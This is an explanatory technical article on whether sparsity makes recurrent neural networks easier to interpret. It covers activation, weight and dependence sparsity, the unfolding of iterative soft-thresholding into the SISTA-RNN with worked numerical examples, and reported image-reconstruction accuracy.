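# Sparse recurrent networks: does sparsity make sequence models easier to explain?

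## What is a recurrent network, and what counts as explaining one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a machine-learning model for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the samples of a sound recording or the readings of a patient's monitor. It processes the sequence one element at a time, after each one updating a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which carries everything the network retains about earlier elements. Engineers have long used RNNs for speech recognition and machine translation, and recurrent layers now make up much of some large language models.

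The hidden state also makes these networks hard to explain. Training sets thousands or billions of weights, and usually produces a hidden state whose entries all depend on one another. Several groups have tried to make recurrent networks easier to explain through sparsity, which means making most of some set of numbers zero. Some derive the network from an algorithm that already assumes sparse signals. Others delete connections, limit the information each unit receives, or look for sparse components in a trained network without changing it. Whether these methods help depends on which numbers are sparse and on what counts as an explanation.

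### The basic equations

Two equations define the plainest kind of recurrent network, in the notation of *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery* (2016), by Wisdom, Powers and colleagues:

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

y_t = U h_t + c

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and y_t is the output. Each entry of h_t is the value of one hidden unit. The new hidden state depends on the previous one through the recurrence matrix W and on the new input through the input matrix V. The output matrix U turns the hidden state into an output, with c as a constant offset. The matrices stay the same at every step. The nonlinear function σ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, in a network with a single hidden unit, W = 0.5, V = 1 and the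 ReLU, the inputs 1, 0, 0 produce the hidden states 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the first input still affects the hidden state two steps later.

A stacked RNN has several such layers, each of which receives the hidden state of the layer below along with its own previous state. A plain RNN computes every unit from scratch at each step, whereas the two common gated designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), keep the existing content and add to it, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. In the GRU, each unit moves part of the way from its old value to a candidate new value, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how far. The LSTM has separate gates that control how much old content a unit forgets, how much new content it adds and how much of the result it outputs.

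Gates can improve a recurrent network's predictions. On one set of raw speech recordings, with about 169,000 parameters in every network, Chung and colleagues measured a test loss of 6.44 for the plain network, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM (lower is better). On music, the three had similar losses. Gates also add more to explain, because each one is a function of the whole input and the whole previous state. An LSTM therefore has four dense recurrence matrices instead of the plain network's one.

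Some current language models have recurrent layers with no nonlinearity between steps. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, write this family as H_i = A(x_i) H_{i−1} + B(x_i). The state H is a matrix, and each new state is a linear function of the old one, although A and B depend on the current input. One member of the family, Kimi Delta Attention, works as a correctable memory, as described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report of a model that uses it. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), the layer looks up the value that its state associates with the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference, while obsolete content decays. Designers usually mix such layers with attention layers, which keep every earlier token available but need memory that grows with the text. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*,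 a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of attention.

### Why a dense network resists explanation

After ordinary training, practically every entry of W is nonzero. Every unit can then affect every other unit at each step, and the number of routes for that influence grows with each further step. The plain network that Chung and colleagues trained on music had 100 hidden units and therefore 10,000 recurrent weights, about half its parameters. There are 10,000 routes from one of its units to another three steps later, because the influence can pass through any of 100 units after the first step and any of 100 after the second. Over ten steps there are 10^18 routes. A single weight lies on a great many of them, so we can learn very little about what it does by looking at it alone.

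Units are not much easier to read than weights. A unit may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units and lets them overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units also arise in models with capacity to spare, and that a rotation can produce them, so a larger network would not necessarily have cleaner units. Suppose a network has two units in which to keep two facts about a sequence, a and b. It can store a in one unit and b in the other, or it can store (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The rotated arrangement loses no information, since a later matrix can undo it, but both units now respond to both facts. Training that rewards only accurate outputs gives no strong reason to prefer the readable arrangement.

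Experiments suggest that the recurrent states of language models mix their contents. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which combine attention with recurrence. They had each model process a text, reset either the recurrent state or the attention memory, kept the other, and then asked a question. With only the recurrent state, the models' accuracy at returning an exact item from a short list fell to zero, but they kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy at answering in a language that the text had prescribed. They also tended to answer yes when asked whether "sunlight" had been in a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state apparently kept parts of the words but not how they were combined.

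Afendulev and colleagues concede that resetting half of a model's memory might itself cause some of these failures. They therefore also paired the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second. This supports the claim that the attention memory and the recurrent state have different roles, but it does not directly test the word-mixing result. Pointing to one number and naming the item stored there is unlikely to explain a state of this kind.

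### Three things that can be sparse

Activation sparsity means that few hidden units are nonzero at a given step. Weight sparsity means that few of the network's connection weights are nonzero. Dependence sparsity means that each unit's update rule uses few of the available inputs and units. These properties are easy to confuse, but a network of four units is enough to show how they differ. In this example, the network uses the ReLU, and the input sets the starting state and is zero afterward, so only the recurrence changes the state from then on.

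In a *competing* version, W has 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The new value of each unit is its old value minus the sum of the other three, or zero if that is negative. The state (3, 1, 0, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) and stays there. At most one unit can exceed the sum of the others, so at most one unit is active after the first update. Yet all 16 weights are nonzero, so every unit's update uses all four units.

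In a *hub* version, units 2, 3 and 4 copy their own previous values, and unit 1 averages the previous values of all four units. Only 7 of the 16 weights are nonzero. With a thousand units, the same design has 1,999 nonzero weights out of a million. If the network starts with four positive values, all four units remain active, and unit 1 still depends on all of them.

Dependence sparsity without sparse weights requires a slightly richer network, because in the plain equation, if every row of W has few nonzero entries, W is sparse too. A *cancelling* version multiplies the state by two matrices in turn, h_t = σ(A B h_{t−1}), where A and B both have the rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). All 32 weights are nonzero, but the product of A and B is the identity matrix, so the cross-effects cancel and each unit depends only on its own previous value. This example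 is artificial. A more natural one is a network in which a small dense subnetwork computes each unit's update from one or two inputs.

| Version | Active units | Nonzero weights | Most units that any one update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | at most 1 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 4 |
| Hub | 4 of 4 | 7 of 16 | 4 |
| Cancelling | 4 of 4 | 32 of 32 | 1 |

These kinds of sparsity often occur together in practice. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. They also imposed mild activation sparsity, with 1 in 4 activations nonzero, and found that sparser weights made some of the other internal activations sparser too.

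Lachapelle (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, gives a theory of dependence sparsity for data that arise from hidden factors, each of which depends on only a few past factors or observed variables. If the pattern of dependencies meets a certain condition, a model that learns the factors and keeps their dependencies sparse can recover the true factors, though not their order. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) covers more general cases but gives a weaker guarantee, since some factors may stay entangled. Its proof assumes, among other things, that factors do not influence one another within a single time step. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, apply a related idea in practice by penalising a recurrent network for carrying excess information from step to step.

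### Counting nonzero numbers

The direct measure of sparsity is the ℓ0 count, ‖h‖₀, which is the number of nonzero entries in a vector h. It is 1 for (3, 0, 0, 0) and 3 for (1, 1, 1, 0). Gradient-based training, which adjusts each number a little in the direction that lowers a loss, cannot use this count directly. Moving an entry from 1 to 0.99 leaves the count unchanged, so the slope there is zero.

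The usual stand-in is the ℓ1 sum of absolute values, ‖h‖₁ = |h_1| + … + |h_n|, which is added to the loss after being multiplied by a factor λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Its slope is +1 or −1 at every nonzero entry, however small, so the push towards zero never weakens and many entries end up at exactly zero. With a penalty on the sum of squares, the push fades as an entry shrinks, which tends to leave many small nonzero numbers.

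The ℓ1 sum is only a stand-in for the ℓ0 count. Both (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) have an ℓ1 sum of 3, although they have one and three nonzero entries. The ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the entries it keeps. Suppose a single number h should match a target z, and we choose h to minimise ½(h − z)² + λ|h| with λ = 0.5. A target of 0.4 gives h = 0, as intended, but a target of 3 gives h = 2.5. Both measures apply to weights as well as to hidden units. For weights, Gao and colleagues enforce the ℓ0 count directly by zeroing all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step.

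### Three standards of explanation

A sparse network may be called "interpretable" because a person can understand it, because it contains a small and faithful circuit, or because its parameters have a meaning in a stated model. A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

A model meets the standard of human understanding only if a person can predict, check or correct what it does. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for humans to understand, and stress that these constraints differ from field to field. Sparsity is usually one of them for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past strokes, but generally not for photographs, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be clear. They also hold that sparsity almost always reduces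 accuracy, at least in very small models, but see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On this view, sparsity and interpretability are different properties, and only studies with users can show whether sparsity made a model more interpretable.

A person's understanding of a model can also be wrong, because an explanation that is easy to follow may describe a different model. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS and found that race mattered in the approximation. Rudin and colleagues think ProPublica was wrong to conclude that race mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself.

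The circuit standard guards against this kind of error. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour, and it is faithful if interventions on the network confirm that it does. Gao and colleagues hold everything outside the circuit at its average activity and check that the behaviour persists. They then disable only the circuit and check that the behaviour breaks down. A small circuit leaves less to study, but they call size "only a proxy for interpretability". They spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits to work out what it did.

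Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a related test to individual weights. They had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, then checked the rule on text that wasn't used to write it. In two weight-sparse transformers, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most weights in the sparse models still failed. If a weight has a meaning by this test, that is a finding about the trained network, since training might just as well have produced a weight without one.

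Under the model standard, the weights have meanings assigned in advance. Wisdom and colleagues derived a recurrent network, the SISTA-RNN, from an algorithm for recovering sparse signals. Its weight matrices are formulas in the algorithm's step size and the quantities of an explicit statistical model, such as a dictionary of signal patterns. The coefficient λ on the ℓ1 sum enters through the nonlinearity, where it helps set the threshold below which a hidden unit becomes zero. They therefore call the weights "perfectly interpretable", though the claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. In their experiment, which reconstructs images column by column, the dictionary is a 128 by 128 matrix. Each of its 16,384 entries has a definite meaning, the contribution of one pattern to one pixel, but a reader who doesn't already know the patterns will learn little from the list.

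Wisdom and colleagues wrote, "Our goal is not human interpretability, but model interpretability". By model interpretability they meant that every component of the network has a basis in an explicit probabilistic model, which an LSTM unit lacks. They presented the network as a better starting point for building models that people can understand, and left that step to later work.

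## How does a sparse recovery algorithm become a recurrent network?

Sparse recovery means finding the sparse code behind an observation that is noisy and usually incomplete. In the image experiment of Wisdom and colleagues, for example, the algorithm receives only 32 measurements of each 128-pixel column. Infinitely many columns would produce the same 32 numbers. The problem becomes manageable if the true column combines only a few known patterns, because far fewer such columns fit the measurements.

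The usual model of the observation is

x = ADh + noise

The columns of the dictionary D are the known patterns, or atoms. The code h sets how much of each atom to use, so Dh is the signal. The measurement matrix A describes how the sensor turns the signal into the shorter vector x. To recover the code, we look for the h that minimises

½‖x − ADh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is half the sum of squared differences between the actual measurements and those predicted from h. The second is the ℓ1 penalty on the code.

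### Iterative soft-thresholding

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises this objective in small steps. The squared error is smooth and has a gradient everywhere, but the ℓ1 term has a corner at zero, so ISTA handles the two terms separately. It first takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, with step size 1/α:

u = h + (1/α) DᵀAᵀ(x − ADh)

The term in brackets is the part of the observation that the current code does not account for. Multiplying it by DᵀAᵀ compares this remainder with the sensor's measurement of each atom and raises the code entries for the atoms that match.

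ISTA then brings back the penalty. Near the current estimate, it approximates the squared error by a simpler quadratic with the same slope and with curvature α in every direction. Completing the square leaves a problem in which u is the target:

minimise ½‖h − u‖² + (λ/α)‖h‖₁

The entries of h don't interact here, so we can solve for each one separately. If an entry h_i is positive, the slope is h_i − u_i + λ/α, which is zero at h_i = u_i − λ/α. That solution is positive only if u_i exceeds λ/α. By symmetry, the solution is h_i = u_i + λ/α if u_i is below −λ/α. Otherwise, the best choice is exactly zero. This rule is called soft-thresholding, written soft_b(u) for a threshold b, and it explains the shrinkage in the earlier example of a single number and its target.

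Putting the two steps together gives the whole algorithm in one line, where k counts iterations:

h^(k) = soft_{λ/α}( (I − (1/α)DᵀAᵀAD) h^(k−1) + (1/α)DᵀAᵀx )

This already has the form of a network layer. It adds a matrix times the previous state to a matrix times the input, then applies a nonlinearity to each entry. α should be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀAᵀAD, which is the steepest curvature of the squared error, so that the steps don't overshoot.

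An example with two atoms shows what the first matrix does. Suppose the measured versions of the atoms each have length 1 and are very similar, with an inner product of 0.9. The observation equals the measured first atom, λ is 0.1 and α is 2. The best code is (0.9, 0), which uses only the first atom, with a coefficient slightly below 1. But starting from zero, the first iteration gives (0.45, 0.40), because the second atom fits the observation almost as well. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix are −0.45, so in later iterations each positive entry lowers the other. The code eventually uses only the first atom, but the second entry doesn't reach zero until iteration 44.

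### Learning the iterations

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) set out to address ISTA's slow convergence. They wrote ISTA as a recursion with two matrices, a filter matrix applied to the input and a "mutual inhibition matrix" applied to the previous estimate. ISTA computes both from the dictionary. Their learned version, LISTA, stops after a fixed number of iterations and learns both matrices and the thresholds from examples. It uses the same inhibition matrix in every iteration. For each training input, they computed the optimal code with a conventional solver, then adjusted the network so its output came closer to that code.

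One iteration of LISTA was as accurate as 18 iterations of FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, on 10-by-10-pixel patches of natural images when the code had 100 entries. With 400 entries, FISTA needed 35 iterations to match it. LISTA can be faster because it only has to work on inputs that resemble its training data, whereas ISTA works on any input. Gregor and LeCun warn that LISTA is not guaranteed to converge to the true code if it runs for more iterations than it was trained for.

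*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) proves that LISTA can converge as layers are added only if its two learned matrices approach a particular relation to each other. Networks with that relation built in had fewer parameters and performed better. In this case, keeping some of the algorithm's structure helped accuracy as well as interpretation.

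*Deep Unfolding* (Hershey, Le Roux and Weninger, 2014) generalized the idea to models whose hidden quantities are estimated by repeating an update. The method fixes the number of repetitions, treats each one as a network layer, and trains the layers on the final output. Earlier work on unfolding, including work on sparse coding, had kept one set of parameters for all layers, but Hershey and colleagues recommended untying them so that each layer has its own copy. They argued that training a shared set only tunes the original model, while untied layers can compute things that the original algorithm cannot. They acknowledged that the extra freedom risks overfitting.

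LISTA is recurrent in the limited sense that it applies the same matrix repeatedly while processing one fixed input. It has no memory of earlier inputs, so a recurrent network for sequences needs a second kind of recurrence, from one time step to the next.

### Adding a previous time step

Wisdom and colleagues obtained this second recurrence by assuming that each signal is roughly predictable from the one before. A matrix F makes the prediction. If ĥ_{t−1} is the code already found for the previous step, the previous signal is Dĥ_{t−1} and the predicted new signal is FDĥ_{t−1}. The objective for step t penalises departures from it:

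½‖x_t − ADh_t‖² + λ₁‖h_t‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖Dh_t − FDĥ_{t−1}‖²

The new term is another sum of squares, so it belongs with the smooth part of the objective. In effect, the prediction acts as a set of extra measurements. Appending √λ₂ FDĥ_{t−1} to the observation and √λ₂ D to AD turns this back into the original problem, and the ISTA update applies as before. The gradient of the smooth part is now

Dᵀ(AᵀA + λ₂I)Dh_t − DᵀAᵀx_t − λ₂DᵀFDĥ_{t−1}

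and a gradient step followed by soft-thresholding gives the update for sequential ISTA, or SISTA:

h_t^(k) = soft_{λ₁/α}( [I − (1/α)Dᵀ(AᵀA + λ₂I)D] h_t^(k−1) + (1/α)DᵀAᵀx_t + (λ₂/α)DᵀFDĥ_{t−1} )

At each time step, SISTA starts from the predicted code, h_t^(0) = DᵀFDĥ_{t−1}. Multiplying by Dᵀ turns a signal back into a code if D is orthogonal, as it is in the experiments. SISTA then runs K iterations, takes the result as ĥ_t and outputs the signal Dĥ_t.

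Some later designs replace the squared penalty with a penalty on the absolute differences between successive codes, which leads to a different nonlinearity (Luong, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2020, *Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted $\ell_1$-$\ell_1$ Minimization*).

### The statistical model behind the objective

The objective also follows from a probabilistic model, and this is where the parameters get their meanings. In the model, the observation x_t is ADh_t plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of a code, given the previous one, is proportional to

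exp( −ν₁‖h_t‖₁ − (ν₂/2)‖Dh_t − FDh_{t−1}‖² )

So codes are more probable if they are sparse and if they produce a signal close to the prediction. The number ν₁ sets how strongly the model favours sparsity, and ν₂ is the precision of the prediction, meaning the inverse of its error variance. Finding the most probable h_t with the previous code held fixed is the same as minimising the SISTA objective, with λ₁ = σ²ν₁ and λ₂ = σ²ν₂. (Wisdom and colleagues give both with an additional factor of 2, which does not fit the ½ in front of their squared error.)

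Each parameter therefore corresponds to a property of the signal or the sensor. The matrix A represents how the sensor measures the signal, D lists the patterns that signals contain, and F describes how signals change over time. A large λ₁ means that the measurements are noisy or the codes are very sparse. A large λ₂ means that the prediction is reliable compared with the measurements.

The inverse step size α is different because it belongs to the solver, not the statistical model. If SISTA ran to convergence, any α large enough for stable steps would lead to the same answer. A three-layer network runs only three iterations, so even before training, its output depends partly on the model and partly on α and how far the solver got. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) more generally separates parameters that define an objective from those that control how an algorithm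 approaches its minimum.

### From SISTA to network weights

To turn SISTA into a network, we draw each iteration as a layer and each time step as a stack of layers. Three kinds of matrix feed the hidden layers: V^(k) carries the input to layer k, W^(k) carries the state from the previous time step, and S^(k) carries the state of the layer below. The SISTA quantities determine every weight, with P = DᵀFD turning the previous code into a predicted code. The last column gives the values for a small example below.

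| Part of the network | Formula in SISTA quantities | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V^(k), every layer | (1/α)DᵀAᵀ | 0.5 |
| W^(1) | ((α + λ₂)/α)P − (1/α)Dᵀ(AᵀA + λ₂I)DP | 0.5 |
| W^(k), higher layers | (λ₂/α)P | 0.25 |
| S^(k), higher layers | I − (1/α)Dᵀ(AᵀA + λ₂I)D | 0.25 |
| Threshold of each unit | λ₁/α | 0.2 |
| U (output) | D | 1 |

W^(1) has a longer formula than the other recurrence matrices because the first layer has no layer below it. That layer's starting estimate is the predicted code, so W^(1) combines the operations that S and W perform separately in higher layers. The constant offset c in the output is zero. Soft-thresholding replaces the ReLU. If codes cannot be negative, soft-thresholding becomes a ReLU applied after subtracting the threshold.

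The resulting network, the SISTA-RNN, differs from an ordinary stacked RNN in two ways. First, every layer receives the input x_t, because the gradient compares the current estimate with x_t at every iteration. In an ordinary stack, only the first layer receives the input. Second, every layer receives the final state of the previous time step, ĥ_{t−1}, whereas in an ordinary stack each layer receives its own previous state. Wisdom, Powers and colleagues explain in *Building Recurrent Networks by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding for Sequential Sparse Recovery* that the final state is the best available estimate of the previous code, so there is no reason to use a cruder one from a lower layer.

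Both differences matter for explanation. Before training, the layers of a SISTA-RNN hold successive estimates of the same code, so unit 17 corresponds to the same atom in every layer, whereas the units numbered 17 in an ordinary stack can be unrelated. The SISTA-RNN also carries only one vector from step to step, however many layers it has, so a person would have less state to read.

### An example with one unit

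In a simple example, the signal is a single number and A = D = F = 1. The sensor then reports the signal directly, the dictionary has one atom, and the predicted signal equals the previous one. The network has three layers, with α = 2, λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.5. The first input is 1.0, and the state before it is zero.

The first layer computes 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and subtracts the threshold of 0.2, which gives 0.3. The second layer starts with the same 0.5, adds 0.25 × 0.3 from the layer below, and subtracts 0.2, which gives 0.375. The third gives 0.394. The exact minimum is 0.4, and each layer removes three quarters of the remaining error.

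If the second input is 0.3, the first layer receives 0.5 × 0.3 from the input and 0.5 × 0.394 from the previous state. Their sum is 0.347, and thresholding leaves 0.147. The second layer adds 0.150 from the input, 0.037 from the layer below and 0.098 from the previous state, and thresholding leaves 0.085. The third layer ends at 0.070.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
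| Step 1, input 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.400 |
| Step 2, input 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.085 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Step 2, if λ₂ is 0 throughout | 0.213 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

Without the link between steps, an input of 0.3 gives an exact code of zero, because it is smaller than λ₁. The first two layers still give positive values, but only because the algorithm starts from the previous code, and the third layer's output is zero. With the link, the previous code keeps the unit active. The exact code is positive whenever x_t + λ₂ĥ_{t−1} exceeds λ₁, so a previous code of 0.394 lowers the smallest input that activates the unit from 0.4 to about 0.2. The model standard makes this kind of explanation possible, and few people could extract it from the gates of an LSTM.

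The derivation takes a shortcut by never revising an earlier code. In the example, minimising the sum of the objectives for both steps together would give codes of about 0.309 and 0.036, because the weak second input is evidence that the first was partly noise. Wisdom and colleagues instead fix each code as soon as its observation arrives, because they want an output without delay. A network that runs forward through time has to do the same, so its codes are not the most probable ones given the whole sequence.

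### Shared and separate parameters

Before training, a SISTA-RNN with the weights in the first table computes exactly what SISTA computes. Wisdom and colleagues start training from those weights. How the trained weights can be interpreted depends partly on what training can change.

In the version presented as interpretable, training adjusts SISTA's own parameters, which all layers share. With 128 pixels, 32 measurements and three layers, the network's matrices contain 110,592 weights, but 36,995 numbers determine all of these weights and the initial state. Whatever values training finds, the layers still carry out steps of the same algorithm with the same parameters. In *Building Recurrent Networks*, Wisdom and colleagues instead train the layers separately, which amounts to giving each layer its own A, D, F, α, λ₁ and λ₂.

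Giving each layer its own parameters weakens the interpretation. Suppose that in the one-unit example training lowers the second layer's threshold to 0.1 and leaves the third's at 0.2. With α still at 2, the second layer's threshold now corresponds to λ₁ = 0.2 and the third's to λ₁ = 0.4. For the first input, the second layer moves towards a minimum at 0.533 and the third towards one at 0.4. Each layer still has the form of a SISTA step, but the network as a whole no longer minimises a single objective that we could write down and examine. Shlezinger and colleagues describe the interpretability of such networks as "structural here rather than global". Hershey and colleagues' main reason for untying the parameters is that it lets the network go beyond the original model, which is also a reason to be careful about reading its weights as parameters of that model.

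Researchers have also used the correspondence to interpret networks that were not derived from an algorithm. A unitary RNN has complex-valued states and a recurrence matrix that preserves the length of the state vector. Wisdom and colleagues note that a single layer of the SISTA-RNN has the same form but without these two properties. Wisdom (2018), in *Theory and Applications of Sparse Model-Based Recurrent Neural Networks*, concludes that we can interpret unitary RNNs as an unfolded sparse coding algorithm.

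For a single layer, though, such an interpretation is easy to find. A one-unit network with soft-thresholding, W = 0.5, V = 1 and U = 1 is a SISTA-RNN with α = 0.5, A = 0.5 and F = 1, so that the signal tends to stay constant, but also one with α = 0.25, A = 0.25 and F = 2/3, so that the signal tends to decay. More generally, for almost any single layer with soft-thresholding, one shared threshold and an invertible output matrix, we can solve for values of A, D and F that reproduce its weights, and usually for many different sets of them. The interpretation therefore tells us little unless something else constrains it, such as a known measurement matrix or several layers that have to share the same parameters.

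### Which weights are sparse

The SISTA-RNN has sparse codes by design, but its connections need not be sparse. In the image experiment, Wisdom and colleagues set F to the identity matrix because neighbouring columns of a photograph tend to be similar. D consists of orthogonal wavelets, which are short oscillating patterns at several scales. The entries of A all have the same small magnitude and randomly chosen signs, so none are zero.

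For these choices, P is the identity matrix, and the recurrence matrices above the first layer reduce to (λ₂/α)I. Only 128 of the 16,384 entries in each matrix are nonzero, so this part of the network is very easy to interpret: each unit receives only its own previous final value.

The other hidden-layer matrices are dense. Each measurement adds or subtracts all 128 pixels, so practically every atom contributes to every measurement, and V has few or no zeros. AᵀA combines pixels from across the whole column, which makes S dense too. The first recurrence matrix, I − (1/α)DᵀAᵀAD, is dense for the same reason. It doesn't contain λ₂ because SISTA starts at the prediction, where the penalty for departing from the prediction has zero gradient. In a three-layer network, roughly two thirds of the weights feeding the hidden layers are nonzero. Each first-layer unit uses all 32 measurements and nearly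 all 128 entries of the previous state.

So the SISTA-RNN has activation sparsity without dependence sparsity, much like the competing network in the earlier four-unit example. Its dense weights help produce the sparse codes. As the example with two similar atoms showed, an algorithm can settle on one explanation of the data only if the entries of the code can suppress one another, and when a random sensor mixes everything together, almost any two atoms overlap to some extent.

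Some of these connections may be unnecessary. To save computation, Gregor and LeCun held the smallest entries of LISTA's inhibition matrix at zero during training. Removing about 80 percent of the entries raised the error of a one-iteration network from about 1.6 to about 2.0. They had to impose these zeros as an extra constraint because neither the ℓ1 penalty on the code nor the unfolding produces sparse weights.

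Sparse codes simplify the network at any single time step. A zero entry contributes nothing to the next matrix product, so if 10 of the 128 entries in the previous state are nonzero, the recurrent input to a first-layer unit is a sum of at most 10 terms. But a different 10 may be nonzero at the next step, so an explanation of the whole sequence cannot leave out the other 118.

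## How accurate are networks built this way?

Most accuracy tests of unfolded recurrent networks involve reconstructing a signal from too few measurements, the task for which sparse recovery was invented. For *Building Recurrent Networks* (2017), Wisdom and colleagues converted photographs from the Caltech-256 collection to greyscale and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. The network reconstructs each photograph column by column, using 32 fixed random measurements per column and what it retains about earlier columns. They trained three-layer networks on 24,485 images and tested them on another 3,061.

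They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), with higher values being better. A gain of 1 dB cuts the squared error by about a fifth, and a gain of 3 dB cuts it by about half. The table combines their 2017 results with the 2016 paper's results on the same task for the LSTM and the SISTA-RNN with shared parameters.

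| Method | Trained on images | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISTA, 3 iterations | no | 4,740 | 12.1 |
| SISTA, run to convergence | no | 3,530 | 13.4 |
| SISTA, run to convergence, oracle start | no | 2,400 | 15.0 |
| ℓ1-homotopy, oracle start | no | 1,490 | 17.1 |
| LSTM | yes | 727 | 20.7 |
| Generic RNN | yes | 720 | 20.7 |
| SISTA-RNN, random start | yes | 637 | 21.2 |
| SISTA-RNN, SISTA start, shared parameters | yes | 584 | 21.7 |
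| SISTA-RNN, SISTA start, separate layers | yes | 541 | 22.2 |

ℓ1-homotopy is an earlier sparse recovery algorithm. It had two advantages over the trained networks: it solved for three columns at a time, and it began with the true code of each image's first column, which is the "oracle" help in the table. It still came 3.6 dB below the generic RNN. More computation does little for SISTA either. Running it to convergence took up to 1,825 iterations and raised the result from 12.1 to only 13.4 dB, so stopping after three iterations is not its main problem. A wavelet dictionary, an identity matrix for prediction and two tuned penalties are a poor description of photographs compared with what a network can learn from thousands of them. Most of the SISTA-RNN's 5.1 dB lead over ℓ1-homotopy therefore comes from training, and the generic RNN had that benefit too.

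### Architecture and initialisation

The generic RNN is a better baseline. It has the same number of layers and the same soft-thresholding nonlinearity, but its layers are connected as in an ordinary stacked RNN. The best SISTA-RNN beats it by 1.5 dB. A 0.5 dB lead remains when the SISTA-RNN starts from random weights, so we can attribute that part to the architecture, in which every layer receives the input and the final state of the previous step. The other 1.0 dB comes from starting at SISTA's weights. The split is more even in MSE, which falls by 83 from the architecture and 96 from the initialisation.

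Initialising the network with SISTA's weights gives it a description of the sensor, because those weights contain the measurement matrix A. A randomly initialised network has to learn from examples how the sensor mixes 128 pixels into 32 numbers. This is a legitimate advantage where engineers know their sensor, as they often do, but it wouldn't carry over to tasks such as next-word prediction, where nobody can write down A.

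The shared-parameter version gives the best evidence that the sparse model itself is useful. In 2016, Wisdom and colleagues trained only SISTA's own 36,995 parameters, about a third as many as the generic RNN has, and still beat the RNN by 1.0 dB, so the gain can't come from having more parameters. Giving each layer its own parameters added another 0.5 dB in 2017, but the two experiments also started from different penalty strengths, so we can't attribute the whole difference to this change.

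The LSTM did no better than the generic RNN, despite its gates. Wisdom and colleagues suggest that soft-thresholding may suit the task better than the LSTM's nonlinearities. They also mention a reviewer's suggestion that the columns of an image may have no long-term dependencies for an LSTM to exploit. The SISTA-RNN trained faster than both of the other networks.

The gains are modest, though. On the two test images that Wisdom and colleagues show in their 2017 paper, the SISTA-RNN leads the generic RNN by only 0.2 and 0.6 dB. They also report only one result per network, without the spread over repeated runs.

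### Assuming that changes are sparse

SISTA penalises the squared difference between the new signal and its prediction. One change of size 10 is penalised as much as a hundred changes of size 1, so the algorithm favours many small changes over a few large ones. Video often has a few large changes instead, because most of the picture stays still while a few things move.

Le, Van Luong and Deligiannis (2019), in *Designing Recurrent Neural Networks by Unfolding an L1-L1 Minimization Algorithm*, therefore assumed that the change in the code is itself sparse. Their objective is

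½‖x_t − ADh_t‖² + λ₁‖h_t‖₁ + λ₂‖h_t − Gh_{t−1}‖₁

where G predicts the new code from the old one. The second ℓ1 term favours codes in which most entries equal their predictions exactly.

Unfolding works as before, except that the ℓ1 terms now have two corners, one at zero and one at the predicted value. Write γ₁ = λ₁/α and γ₂ = λ₂/α for the two thresholds, u for the result of the gradient step and v for the predicted value of the same entry. If v is not negative, the activation function of this network, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN, is

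| Range of u | New value |
|---|---|
| u ≥ v + γ₁ + γ₂ | u − γ₁ − γ₂ |
| v + γ₁ − γ₂ ≤ u < v + γ₁ + γ₂ | v |
| γ₁ − γ₂ ≤ u < v + γ₁ − γ₂ | u − γ₁ + γ₂ |
| −γ₁ − γ₂ ≤ u < γ₁ − γ₂ | 0 |
| u < −γ₁ − γ₂ | u + γ₁ + γ₂ |

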